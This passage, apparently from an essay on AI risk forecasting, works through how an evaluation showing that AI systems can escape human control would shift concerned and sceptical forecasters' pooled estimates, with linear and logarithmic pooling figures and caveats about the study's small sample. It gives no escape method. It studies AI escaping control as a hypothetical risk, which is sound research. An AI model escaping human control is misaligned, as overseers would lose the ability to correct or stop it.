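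A finding that AI systems can escape human control would be more informative. If evaluators report the abilities that Blake and Yael considered, the median estimates become 25 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the sceptics. If they don't, the estimates are 22.8 and 0.1 percent. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 13.0 percent if the abilities are reported and 11.4 percent if they aren't, while logarithmic pooling gives 5.5 and 1.7 percent. Under both rules, the finding makes a larger difference than a Bayes factor of 3 with t at 0.25. A reader can also learn from it without deciding whose forecasts to trust.

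These figures come from 22 people, who were advised to spend only about ten minutes on most questions. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked only about single events, not combinations. Five surprises at once could change people's estimates much more than their answers to single questions suggest, and since 2023 AI has advanced in coding, mathematics and hacking at the same time.
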